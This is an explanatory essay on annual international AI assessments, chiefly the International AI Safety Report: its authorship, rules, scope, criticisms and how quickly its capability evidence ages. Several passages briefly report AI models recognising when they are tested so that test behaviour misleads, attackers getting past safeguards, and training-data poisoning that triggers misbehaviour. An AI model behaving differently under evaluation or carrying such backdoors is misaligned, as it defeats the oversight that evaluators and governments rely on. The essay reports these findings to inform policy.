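# Annual international assessments of AI: what they can and cannot do for governance

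## What scientific assessments and horizon scans are meant to do

A scientific assessment is a review in which appointed experts judge what the existing evidence on a policy question shows, how certain the findings are and where experts disagree. Governments have commissioned such reviews for decades on subjects such as climate change, the ozone layer and acid rain, and more recently on artificial intelligence. The main examples for AI are the International AI Safety Report, which the British government launched with the backing of other countries in November 2023, and the reports of a United Nations scientific panel. The Safety Report covers general-purpose AI, meaning models and systems that can do many different tasks or be adapted to do so.

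Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, define an assessment as formal, public and meant to help people make decisions. It is formal if an outsider can readily identify who took part, what they produced and who issued it. The requirement that it be public excludes advice that a minister's own scientists give in private. The people its organisers mean to help may work in a government, a company or a charity. The definition leaves open whether the experts do new research or only weigh what others have published.

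Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later. Because the evidence on these developments has not yet settled, scanners work with weaker material than assessors do, and they expect some of what they flag to prove unimportant.

Scientific assessments and horizon scans differ from testing, forecasting and inspection. Suppose a health ministry wants to know whether AI models help untrained people to make a dangerous virus. A tester asks one model a set of laboratory questions and counts the correct answers. A forecaster gives a probability that an untrained person will succeed with AI help before 2030. An inspector visits a developer and checks whether it has installed the safeguards that the law requires. A scientific assessment gathers all the available tests, trials and incident records and gives a judgement of what they show together. It might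 conclude that models answer many virology questions correctly, that few trials have measured whether this helps a beginner in the laboratory, and that experts disagree about how much to infer from test scores. A horizon scan looks for developments that nobody has yet studied, such as a new company that lets customers order experiments from a robotic laboratory.

Assessors depend on other people's tests, and they usually have no power to make a company hand over its results. They also set a cut-off date, after which they add no new evidence to a report. A gap of some months between that date and publication does little damage in a fairly stable field such as radiation science, but it can do a lot in AI. One remedy is the thematic brief, a short assessment of one subject that a panel publishes between its annual reports.

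### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the evidence dilemma when deciding how soon to act on a new technology. They may forbid something harmless or guard against the wrong danger if they act early on weak evidence, but by the time the evidence is strong, the harm may have happened or the technology may have spread too far to control.

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argue in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* that some risks from AI may need international action before they materialise, but that preparing is hard because there is no widely accepted account of where AI development is heading. They also found little research to draw on. For comparison, they cite a recent climate assessment that had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers.

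More research only partly helps, because results about AI are hard to interpret. A model's ability is often measured by its time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a time horizon of four hours finishes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours. It takes judgement to say how dangerous or useful that makes the model outside the test. Some models also show evaluation awareness, the ability to recognise that they are being tested, and their good behaviour in tests is then a poor guide to their behaviour in use.

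Experts can tell a government what kind of weak evidence it has (a few studies that agree, say, or many that conflict) and what further finding would settle the matter, but they cannot remove the dilemma. How much risk to accept in the meantime is a political choice. The UN's climate panel, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), leaves that choice to politicians. Under its rule that its work should be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive, its authors set out options without recommending any.

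### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

Much of the literature on why governments use some assessments and ignore others draws on an account from a group of researchers around Harvard. Cash, Clark and colleagues (2003) suggested in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* that efforts to put science to use are more likely to succeed when they raise the salience, credibility and legitimacy of the information together. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, their 2002 working paper behind that article, defines these terms more fully.

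Salience is how relevant the information is to a choice the user faces. A farmer needs to know when the rain will come as well as how much will fall, and even an accurate forecast is useless to him if it arrives after planting. Credibility is the user's belief that the information meets scientific standards. Most users cannot check this, so they rely on signs such as the reputation of the people and organisations involved or the absence of obvious vested interests. Legitimacy is the user's belief that the process was unbiased and fair and took account of his concerns and circumstances.

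Users judge all three qualities for themselves, so governments can disagree about whether the same document is credible. Cash and colleagues also argue that each quality has a threshold, and that an assessment that falls below it cannot make up for this with the other two. They cite the Global Biodiversity Assessment, which was intended mainly for the governments in the biodiversity treaty. Those governments largely ignored it because it pursued questions of little interest to them. The climate panel had a problem with legitimacy in its early years, when participants from developing countries objected that the process included too few scientists and perspectives from their part of the world.

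The evidence comes from two sets of cases. The working paper covers water management on the US Great Plains, forecasting of El Niño (a periodic warming of the Pacific that shifts rainfall around the world), international agricultural research and North Atlantic fisheries. The water cases illustrate the mechanism. In southwest Nebraska, a local water district and a county adviser brought farmers, state managers and federal scientists together over many years to model the shrinking aquifer. Farmers and managers chose the questions, such as what a cap on pumping would do, and the scientists kept control of the modelling and submitted it for peer review. Several districts in Texas had no such links. By the late 1990s their managers wanted to limit pumping but had no model they could use to persuade farmers or compare options.

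The Global Environmental Assessment project, which Clark and colleagues introduce in their 2006 chapter, comes closer to international reviews written for governments than these four systems, none of which is such a review. Its researchers studied climate assessments from the 1970s to the 1990s, the talks on a biosafety treaty, acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe, and the use of climate and biodiversity assessments in India, where these assessments had far less influence than in rich countries. Other cases were local and involved coastal planners in Maine and Hawai‘i and farmers in Zimbabwe.

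The researchers first looked for what made reports influential in the reports' content and in the ties between authors and users. Halfway through the project, they decided that in almost every case the explanation lay elsewhere. Influence seemed to depend on the long process around a report, in which scientists, officials and other interested people argue, learn and may or may not come to trust one another. So their first piece of advice to practitioners is to "focus on the process, not the report". *Information as Influence*, a companion paper by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues (2002), identifies the rules that organisers can adjust, which cover participation, framing, and scope and content.

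Clark and colleagues acknowledge that they set out to develop propositions and left the testing to others. Their explanation could also become circular. The thresholds have no fixed height and vary by issue and over time, so whenever governments ignore an assessment, an analyst can say afterwards that one of the three qualities fell short. Some of the project's own cases also suggest that influence doesn't depend only on how an assessment is designed. Acid rain assessments gained influence in Central and Eastern Europe largely because the politics around them changed, while the assessments stayed much the same. Clark and colleagues describe the three qualities as necessary rather than sufficient, so they are best taken as a list of ways an assessment can fail.

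Cash and colleagues also found that improving one quality can weaken another. Involving officials in choosing the questions makes an assessment more salient, but outsiders may then suspect that politics has influenced the science. If organisers exclude officials, they protect credibility but risk answering a question that nobody in government has. They may also lose legitimacy if they keep out sceptics and unorthodox experts. Including more participants can restore it, but can also make the framing too broad to fit any one user's decision. These trade-offs are not inevitable. Scientists from developing countries can improve all three qualities by bringing missing knowledge, better questions and a sense of shared ownership. Cash and colleagues acknowledge that they found no formula for balancing the three.

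### How an assessment could change policy

One way assessments can influence governments is by informing their negotiations. Many scholars of international relations doubt that this works, since governments tend to suspect that other governments' information is an attempt to manipulate them. A review by scientists from all sides is one way to address that suspicion, because it gives negotiators facts that no delegation can dismiss as a rival's. Clark and colleagues suggest that states are more open to such facts when their own welfare depends heavily on what other states do. In one case from their project, assessments for a European and North American treaty on air pollution also significantly influenced worldwide talks about long-lasting toxic chemicals.

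An assessment can also put a subject on the agenda. According to the project's climate study, a 1985 assessment at Villach in Austria transformed the debate on climate change, which earlier assessments had failed to do. The study attributes this to both the assessment's content and the political circumstances at the time, so a better report alone may not have the same effect.

Whether governments respond to scientific advice depends less on luck when they have a legal duty to do so. Some treaties have standing scientific committees, which in fisheries agreements may recommend catch quotas to member governments. If the treaty also requires members to consider the advice at a set meeting, they have to accept, change or reject a specific proposal.

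Finally, taking part in an assessment builds expertise. Officials and scientists who spend years on one take home what they learn and know whom to contact in other countries. This may matter most for countries with few specialists of their own, but they need to do substantial work on the assessment, because they would learn much less from just receiving the finished report.

The opposite risk is that a review becomes a reason to wait. A government that does not want to act can announce that it will study the next report's findings, and when that report appears, another is already on the way. Honest statements of uncertainty make this easier. Cash and colleagues note that opponents of an assessment's implications will stress uncertainty and disagreement to attack its credibility. Under the evidence dilemma this is a serious problem, because delay is one of the two errors that governments are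 trying to avoid. Waiting is sometimes right, but if nobody in the government will say what finding would end the wait, that suggests it is an excuse.

### A four-step test of influence

An assessment's effect is easy to overrate because its visible signs are the least informative. The test below orders four kinds of evidence from least to most difficult.

1. Citation: officials cite the report in a law, a strategy or a speech.
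2. Adoption of terms: they take over its definitions, categories or framing of the problem.
3. Credit: the people who made a decision say that the report affected it.
4. Difference: without the report, the decision would probably have been different.

A citation is weak evidence that a report influenced a decision, because an official may add it afterward. Officials' use of the report's terms is stronger evidence, though the terms in both may come from another source. People who credit the report may have taken part in the decision themselves, but ministers have reasons to present a political choice as a scientific one, and they may be polite to a body they funded.

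The most important question is whether an assessment made a difference, which is close to where the project started. Clark and colleagues initially defined influence as the ability to lead governments and others to adopt policies and behaviour that they would not otherwise have adopted. Nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened, so the evidence has to be indirect. It might be a draft law that changed after publication, a proposal that moved forward after being stuck for years, or a similar country that took no part in the assessment and chose differently. Such evidence can show, at most, that the assessment probably made a difference.

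The researchers later widened their definition because their strict focus missed slow and indirect effects. They began to look also for changes in people's goals and beliefs, in institutions and in how people framed an issue. In Maine and Hawai‘i, for instance, projections of sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy but contributed, in varying degrees, to longer-term change. A young assessment can therefore have some influence even if it has not directly changed policy. This is a reason to be patient with AI reviews that are only a few years old, but not to credit them with effects that nobody has yet found.

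### Where the idea of an AI assessment body came from

By 2023 several people had proposed an intergovernmental body to build expert consensus on AI. Ho and colleagues, who included researchers at universities, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, developed the idea as a "Commission on Frontier AI". They also outlined three other institutions, which would set and perhaps monitor standards, spread access to the technology, and pool safety research. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who went on to lead the International AI Safety Report, was a co-author.

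They saw a case for a Commission because experts disagreed sharply about what advanced AI would bring, and the disagreement might worsen as AI's effects grew, making collective action harder. There was little research to assess, so they wanted the Commission to stimulate more through conferences and published research agendas. They also wanted a clear buffer between the experts and the politicians. If legitimacy mattered most, they suggested, the Commission might copy the climate panel's line-by-line approval, in which government delegates agree on each sentence of a summary with the scientists who wrote it. They thought the aim was worthwhile in most circumstances, but that a Commission with broad political representation might fail to build consensus, and that the pace of AI might call for lighter, more nimble panels.

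A year later, an interim version of the British-led report had been published under a one-year mandate, and UN negotiators were drafting plans for a panel of their own. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis et al., 2024) drew on an expert workshop held that summer and concluded that no single body could do all of this assessment work.

They saw trade-offs in an assessment's scope, sources and authorship. A report confined to the risks of advanced AI would frustrate countries more worried about missing the benefits, including China and France. A broad report would be slow, and Britain and the United States might complain that it paid too little attention to the risks. Relying strictly on peer-reviewed work would exclude the most current information, much of which AI companies hold privately. Officials who help with the drafting are more likely to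 accept the result, but they slow the work and may soften its findings, especially where scientists must estimate the likelihood of uncertain outcomes.

So Pouget and colleagues proposed two reports. The UN would produce one through a broad process modelled on the climate panel's, covering benefits as well as risks over a cycle of several years, with governments deeply involved. Independent academics would publish the other, on the risks of advanced AI, at least once a year. They would have editorial control, and governments would do little more than endorse the list of questions. Pouget and colleagues advised the UN against running a purely technical, scientist-led process of its own, because it might dilute the treatment of risk and still lack the legitimacy that comes from involving every member state.

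They found no ideal host for the annual report. The new network of AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that study and test advanced systems, had technical knowledge but represented a small group of mostly wealthy countries. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, had long published yearly expert reports but was unlikely to bring in China as an equal. The International Science Council, which links scientific bodies around the world, was less politically contentious but had less dependable funding.

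The weak point of the plan is the relation between the two reports. Pouget and colleagues wanted them close enough to help each other, for instance through a formal UN request for the annual findings, yet separate enough that a dispute over one would not delay the other. But the reports' findings could conflict, and a reluctant government may then quote whichever suits it. Clark and colleagues had suggested, based on only one or two cases, that an assessment's influence depends on what competing information is available. If only one process were possible, Pouget and colleagues thought a scientific report led by the UN would probably be the most viable. They advised governments to keep the British-led report going until a replacement was ready.

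## The International AI Safety Report: who writes it and what it may say

The International AI Safety Report began in November 2023, when governments at a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a review of the science. Britain, the host, commissioned the report from Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and later kept it going. An interim version by 75 contributors came out in May 2024, the first full edition, by 96, in January 2025, and the second, by more than 100, in February 2026. Between editions, the writers publish short Key Updates.

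The three publications appeared just before or at the AI summits in Seoul, Paris and Delhi. This timing draws attention to them, because ministers are about to discuss AI anyway, but it also means that the summit dates set the writers' deadlines. Bengio (2024) acknowledged in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that the interim version left out many important issues or covered them only briefly because time was short.

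### Making the 2026 edition

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short set of principles and procedures, lets the chair decide the scope, appoint the writers and settle the final wording. He has to seek consensus among the advisers whom governments nominate, but if he cannot find it, he decides. Advisers who still object to a near-final draft may have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government says the climate panel and similar bodies inspired these principles, but the climate panel, with its line-by-line approval, gives nobody comparable power.

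These rules formally covered only the first report and called for a review before any later one. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe much the same arrangement for the second edition. The chair had ultimate responsibility, the writers jointly had "full discretion" over the content, and the governments' nominees gave only technical feedback.

The edition took about a year to produce. Bengio planned it between February and July 2025 with two advisers who had led work on the first report. The lead writers were Stephen Clare, who is independent, and Carina Prunkl of Inria, France's national computer science research institute. The writing team had 33 members, including the two leads. Fourteen work at universities, and many of the others work at research organisations such as Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI. None lists an AI developer as an employer.

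Specialists outside the team read early drafts. The writers then combined the parts and sent the whole draft to the governments' nominees, 24 senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The senior advisers included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the economist Daron Acemoglu. The reviewers came from 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as from civil society. Reviewers of the 2025 edition had included the Chinese developer Zhipu but not OpenAI. No Chinese developer is on the 2026 list. The writers considered all the comments and used those they thought appropriate.

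The governments' nominees form the Expert Advisory Panel. The European Union, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations each nominated a member for the 2026 edition, as did 29 countries:

- Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda
- the Americas: Brazil, Canada, Chile and Mexico
- Asia and the Pacific: Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, Singapore and South Korea
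- Europe: France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom
- the Middle East: Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates

Many of the nominees are officials, although their role is to advise on science. The UK government's July 2025 membership list for the *International AI Safety Report* includes France's national coordinator for AI and a director general from the Turkish industry ministry, alongside professors from Brazil and China and a Sony executive. Panel members also agree to share and promote the findings in their own countries. If Clark and colleagues are right that influence comes from the process around a report, this work may matter as much as commenting on drafts.

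A secretariat runs the project. Nine of its members for the 2026 edition came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests models, and five from Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. Under the 2024 rules, the secretariat advises the chair on whom to appoint as writers, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the resulting edits. It cannot overrule the chair, but it is more involved in the text than a purely clerical office would be.

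### The position of the United States

The United States is missing from the list of nominating countries. It had nominated a Commerce Department official for both the interim version and the 2025 edition, and the membership list of July 2025 still includes another official from that department. When the second edition came out, Bengio confirmed to a journalist that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version.

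It is unclear what signing would have meant, because the 2024 rules don't ask governments to sign anything. In practice, the United States' name disappeared from the panel. The reason is unknown. The administration may have objected to the content, or it may have been withdrawing from international commitments, as it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization the month before. The Department of Commerce did not reply to a request for comment.

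The decision did not stop the report, since governments have no veto over it. Researchers at Stanford, Harvard, Princeton and other American universities helped to write it, and the leading American companies reviewed it, so the government's absence probably did little harm to the edition's scientific quality. It did take away some legitimacy, because the government with the most direct authority over many leading developers can now treat the findings as other countries' work. Bengio said that broader consensus around the world would be better.

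### What the writers may include

The International AI Safety Report is not allowed to make policy recommendations. It can explain, for instance, that a system with several layers of safeguards is harder to misuse than a system with one, but it leaves governments to decide whether to require such layers. The interim version departed from the spirit of this rule when its conclusion invoked the precautionary principle and described an urgent need to put resources into understanding and addressing the risks. That comes close to advice on public spending, though few governments would find it controversial.

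No government approves the text, so none can weaken a finding or delay publication, but none has committed itself to any finding either. Every edition carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the governments that supported it. The British and Indian ministers who wrote forewords to the 2026 edition praised the project as a whole, so they remain free to disregard any part of it.

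Bengio and his team also narrowed the scope in 2026, from 13 sections on particular risks in the 2025 edition to eight. They dropped the sections on bias, privacy, copyright, the environment, market concentration and the gap between countries in AI research, and added one on human autonomy. They now concentrate on "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They argue that careful analysis is most useful where uncertainty is greatest, and that a narrower report leaves the broader social effects of AI to others, including the UN's scientific panel.

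An emerging risk in this sense may already be doing harm. The report still covers criminals' use of AI-generated content for fraud and blackmail but no longer covers biased decisions, although both happen today. The definition therefore doesn't settle the scope by itself, and much depends on the chair's judgement about what belongs at the frontier.

The writers rely on published sources, which under the rules must be of high quality but need not be peer-reviewed. Pouget and colleagues noted that the first report had no way to use classified or proprietary data or to receive views from the public. Outsiders can therefore check most of the evidence, but the writers may miss something a company or an intelligence agency already knows. The 2026 edition draws on evidence published before December 2025, about two months before it came out.

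The rules also require the writers to show where experts disagree and why, and to acknowledge the limits of the evidence. In the summary of effects on jobs, for example, the writers expect general-purpose AI to automate a wide range of mental work. They report that some economists expect new jobs to make up for those lost, while others expect a large fall in employment and wages. They find no overall effect on employment so far, but "some signs" of weaker demand for people early in their careers in certain exposed occupations, such as writing.

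The summary separates a forecast the report's writers accept, a dispute they do not try to resolve, a measured result and a tentative signal. A labour minister who reads it learns that the first warning is unlikely to appear in general unemployment figures but might appear in figures for young writers. The summary gives no probability for either economic outcome, so she cannot use it to decide how much to spend on retraining. Each full section also lists gaps in the evidence, which could be more useful to research funders than to her.

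### What the findings establish

The other main findings divide in a similar way between what the writers think the evidence supports and what they leave open.

| Subject | What the evidence supports | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and groups associated with states already use general-purpose AI. | Whether attackers or defenders will gain more |
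| Biological and chemical weapons | Models can give expert-level laboratory instructions. Several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that new models would help novices. | How far practical obstacles, such as getting materials, still hold attackers back |
| Manipulation | In experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human-written content. | How common its use for manipulation will become |
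| Loss of control | Systems available at the time lacked the capabilities for it, but models had become more likely to recognise tests. | Whether testers are missing dangerous capabilities |
| Progress to 2030 | Trends are consistent with further improvement. | Whether progress will slow, continue or accelerate dramatically |

The report is strongest on whether something happens at all. It offers much less on how often it happens, how much damage it does, or how the good and bad effects will balance out. This is true even of scams and fake intimate images. The report describes these harms as well documented, but also states that there is little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

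This is enough for some decisions. A health ministry can ask laboratories to check their customers without knowing how many novices a model could help. But a legislator deciding how strict a rule should be needs some idea of the size of the risk, which the report often cannot provide.

Evaluation awareness also weakens the other findings, and Bengio and colleagues warn that it could let dangerous capabilities go undetected before release. They also describe an "evaluation gap", in which good test results often overstate how useful a system will be in practice.

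The writers added forecasts and scenarios for the period to 2030. They made the forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction, and took four scenarios from the OECD that range from stagnation to faster progress. These give planners something definite to prepare for, but they exclude very little, and a government could cite one of them to support almost any policy.

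Some of the report's capability figures may need replacing before the next edition. The 2026 edition estimated that AI agents could reliably complete coding tasks that take a human programmer about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier.

### Objections and replies

Some people suspect that the authors share a view of the risks. Bengio and Hinton have warned for years that AI could threaten humanity's existence, and Bengio chooses the writers. Several writers work for organisations that concentrate on severe risks, such as SaferAI and Apollo Research. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton and has dismissed such warnings, is not a contributor. In 2024 Ireland's panel member, Ciarán Seoighe, objected that the interim version's tone was too negative. He feared that policymakers would conclude that the outlook was bleak whatever they did, and that the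 report would therefore influence them less.

The report's contributors have varied views and interests. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, well known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI, were a senior adviser and a writer respectively. Companies with a commercial interest in a more optimistic account read the draft. The interim version includes Seoighe's objection on a page of differing views at the end.

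That answers the complaint about membership better than the complaint about power, because a senior adviser who objects still cannot outvote the chair. The contents pages of the two later editions also list no page of differing views. The panel may have come to agree, or members may have put their objections in footnotes or stopped insisting on them. Readers could more easily tell which of these happened if the team published the reviewers' comments with its replies.

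*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that the 2025 edition of the report treated safety mainly as a technical problem with technical remedies. Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, works in system safety, a branch of engineering that has studied accidents with software for decades. In this tradition, safety belongs to a whole system, which includes the model, the software around it, the people who operate it and the organisation that employs them. A model that gives reliable answers can still be part of an unsafe system, for instance if a hospital gives its staff no time to check them. The 2025 edition acknowledged the value of system safety in its chapter on managing risks but left this out of the summary. Dobbe also complained that the edition did not explain how its writers had chosen their list of risks or whether the list was complete.

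The second edition partly answers Dobbe. The chapter that the 2025 edition called "Technical approaches to risk management" is now called "Risk management", and it covers institutional problems and ways of making society more resilient. He is among the informal reviewers, and Shalaleh Rismani, who had written with him on finding hazards in AI systems, joined as a core writer. His question about how the authors choose the risks has received a less complete answer. Bengio attributes the narrower scope to extensive consultation, without saying who asked for what.

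The objection that the report depends on AI companies is harder to answer. Much of the evidence that attackers use AI comes from the companies' own security teams, and the evidence on biological risk includes the companies' decisions to add safeguards. Companies choose what to publish, and a company may have reasons both to exaggerate its model's power and to hide its faults. For the interim version, Bengio kept company representatives out of the process to avoid conflicts of interest. He then asked companies for evidence because they had driven most of the recent progress and also did research on the risks. Companies reviewed drafts of the later editions.

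The defence against company bias is that companies comment on the report but do not write it, and that the writers mark company sources with an asterisk. In a table of example systems in the 2026 edition, 11 of the 12 citations for language models carry one. This is to be expected in a list of products, since the developer usually publishes the main description, but it illustrates how much of the basic information comes only from developers. The asterisk warns readers of possible bias, but to correct it the writers would need independent tests of the same claims or access to results that companies had chosen not to publish. They have no power to demand either.

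Others object that the report neglects present harms and poorer countries. Pouget and colleagues pointed out that it covers only general-purpose AI and so leaves out recommendation algorithms and facial recognition, which already have large effects on societies. Seoighe regretted the lack of attention to human rights assessments and asked for more on education, democracy and the spread of information. In 2024 Bengio wrote that the next report should say more about the environment and the divide that keeps people in many countries from sharing AI's benefits. The 2025 edition had sections on the environment and on the global divide in AI research, but the 2026 edition has neither.

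The reply is that the UN panel can take up these subjects, and that a short report on a few of them is more useful than a long one on everything. The 2026 edition also covers several present harms, including fraud, intimate images made without consent, and loneliness among some users of AI companions. This division of labour is reasonable if the UN panel does its part, but the countries that most need the missing subjects covered also have the fewest specialists to cover them. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The government of a low-use country may well care more about getting access to AI than about what the most advanced systems can do. The 2026 edition acknowledges that risks may take different forms in different countries, but its choice of subjects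 still reflects the concerns of places where AI is already widely used.

Britain owns the copyright, publishes the report in a government research series and provides most of the secretariat. The 29 nominating countries are a small share of the UN's 193 members, and only three are in Africa. Pouget and colleagues wrote that Britain had set the procedures unilaterally, but the UK government (2025) describes them as agreed by the chair and the panel. Both may be true if Britain drafted the rules and the panel later accepted them, but the other countries would still have had less say than if they had helped draft them.

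In the project's defence, Bengio (2025) wrote in *International AI Safety Report* that Britain's agreement to the writers' complete independence had been important to him. A small group can also produce a report every year, which would be difficult if nearly 200 governments had to agree on it. This is a good reason to accept limited membership for a while, but a weaker reason to make it permanent, because the series depends on the British government's budget and goodwill and could end if that government's priorities changed.

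Britain has promised to provide the secretariat until a suitable long-term international home is agreed. The UK government said in January 2025 that talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact and among the AI safety institutes would inform the choice. It set no date, and when the second edition appeared a year later, the secretariat was still in Britain's institute, with help from Mila.

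## How well the International AI Safety Report kept up with AI progress

The first and second full editions each came out about two months after their cut-off dates. The first was finished on 5 December 2024 and published in January 2025. The interim version of May 2024 is harder to date because its introduction gives no cut-off date, though it lists the most advanced models of the time (GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra).

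Both times, important news came within those two months. In December 2024 OpenAI shared early test results for its new model o3, which did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and science. It was too late to rewrite the edition, so Bengio added a chair's note at the front. He wrote that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including himself, had until recently thought out of reach. The results suggested that developers could overcome earlier limits by giving a model more computing power for each problem. This makes a model more expensive to run, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released R1, a model that showed the cost could fall.

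Bengio told readers to bear in mind that AI had become more capable since his team wrote the risk assessments. He listed the areas that OpenAI's o3 model might affect, including cyberattacks, biological attacks, jobs and loss of control. He did not revise any of those assessments, because nobody outside the company yet knew what the model could do in practice. This was honest, and probably as much as he could responsibly add in a few weeks, but ministers still had to guess how far to adjust each finding.

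The contents page of the second edition lists no note on late developments, although there was material for one. On 29 January 2026, five days before publication, METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* that the length of tasks AI agents can complete had doubled every 89 days since 2024. In the second edition, Bengio and colleagues give a doubling time of about seven months. Two days after publication, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as a "High" cyber risk. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes this classification as a precaution.

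### The two Key Updates

Bengio introduced the Key Updates to shorten the wait between editions. In his foreword to *International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025), published on 15 October 2025, he wrote that AI could change significantly within months and sometimes weeks, too quickly for one publication a year. The main reason for this update was the spread of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering. In an article published the same day, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote that these models had been new in January 2025 and their implications uncertain. By October, millions of people used them every day.

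The update and the article give these figures for the best systems:

| Measure | Around the start of 2025 | By the first Key Update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in over 100 fields) | about 5% | about 25% |
| FrontierMath (problems that take experts hours or days) | about 10% | about 25% |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science questions) | about 75% | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real programming problems) | about 40% | over 60% |
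| Working attacks on known software flaws at the first attempt | under 10% | almost 30% |
| Time horizon at 50% success | about 40 minutes | over two hours |

Bengio and colleagues contrasted these gains with weaker results in more realistic settings. The best agents completed only 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm and fewer than 40% in simulated customer service.

Bengio's team also revised some of its judgements. In May 2024 it had found no strong evidence that AI systems helped people develop biological weapons. By October 2025 it judged that systems might soon be able to help, partly because language models had troubleshot virology protocols better than 94% of the experts tested in one study. The team called the evidence limited and contested.

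Even the update was slightly out of date when it appeared. According to the press release in AAP's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had passed 70% since the text was finalised.

The other update, *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), came out on 25 November 2025 and dealt with safeguards. It reported that skilled attackers given ten attempts could still get past a model's safeguards about half the time. As few as 250 malicious documents in the training data could make a model misbehave in response to particular prompts. At least 12 companies had frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, more than twice as many as a year earlier. These findings were useful, but the second edition covered the same subject only ten weeks later, so the update was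 more a preview of one chapter than a way to keep readers current.

Fewer people worked on the updates than on a full edition. The first update lists 18 writers and the second 13, compared with 33 for the 2026 edition. The governments' nominees again gave technical feedback, and both updates name the same senior advisers. The acknowledgements list five outside specialists in one update and three in the other, while the 2026 edition names about 70 informal reviewers and 18 companies. Some outside organisations may have contributed without being acknowledged, since the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) lists four Australian groups as contributors.

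The Key Updates receive a lighter review than the full editions, which raises the risk of error, but their wording can be more careful. The first Key Update describes a competition in which an AI system found 77% of "synthetic" vulnerabilities, meaning flaws that the organisers had planted. The summary of the 2026 edition describes these as vulnerabilities "present in real software", which a reader could easily take to mean naturally occurring flaws.

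### METR's time horizons

METR's series on time horizons is the fullest measure of how quickly these findings go out of date. Thomas Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks in software and research engineering, ranging from quick bug fixes to features that take days to build. They estimated how long each task takes a skilled person, had AI agents attempt it, and fitted a curve of success against task length, from which they read the time horizon.

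The length of task that the best systems complete half the time rose from a few seconds in 2019 to about two and a half hours in 2025. Users who need more reliable work are limited to much shorter tasks. A system that succeeds half the time on tasks of two and a half hours reaches 80% success only on tasks of about 20 to 30 minutes, and it succeeds on fewer than a quarter of four-hour tasks.

The doubling time depends on the period measured. The 2026 edition gives about seven months, the average over the whole series. But Bengio and colleagues had already reported growth from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August 2025, which implies a doubling time of less than four and a half months. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) later estimated 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. The long average is a sensible choice for anyone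 who thinks the recent speed will not last, but it would have been better to print the recent rate alongside it.

METR's test has also reached its ceiling. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its running chart, METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Finding the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time requires enough tasks that the model fails, and METR has few that are long enough. The series therefore can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed since the spring of 2026.

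The figures below the ceiling are also inexact. In its January 2026 version, METR used a new set of tasks and put GPT-5 at 214 minutes, whereas in the older version it had put the best systems of summer 2025 at little more than 120 minutes. In March, METR corrected its method and cut recent values by up to 20%.

A horizon ten times as long does not make AI ten times as dangerous. The tasks used to measure it are well specified and leave out much that makes real work difficult, such as incomplete information and coordination with others. They also don't test obstacles outside software, such as getting the materials for a biological weapon. Risk may also rise in jumps. If an attack takes a skilled person 20 hours, a rise in the horizon from one hour to five may change little, while a rise from ten to 40 could change a great deal. The success rate that matters also depends on the use. A 5% rate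 may be enough for a criminal who can easily try a thousand times, but 95% would be too low for a hospital system that sets drug doses.

### How fast the evidence ages

If a measured capability doubles every *d* months, evidence that is *t* months old understates it by a factor of 2^(*t*/*d*). The table applies this formula to the 2026 edition, assuming the next edition appears a year later.

| Age of the evidence | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every four months | Doubling every seven months |
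| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two months (at publication) | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Ten months (October 2026) | 11 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Fourteen months (just before the next edition) | 28 | 11 | 4 |

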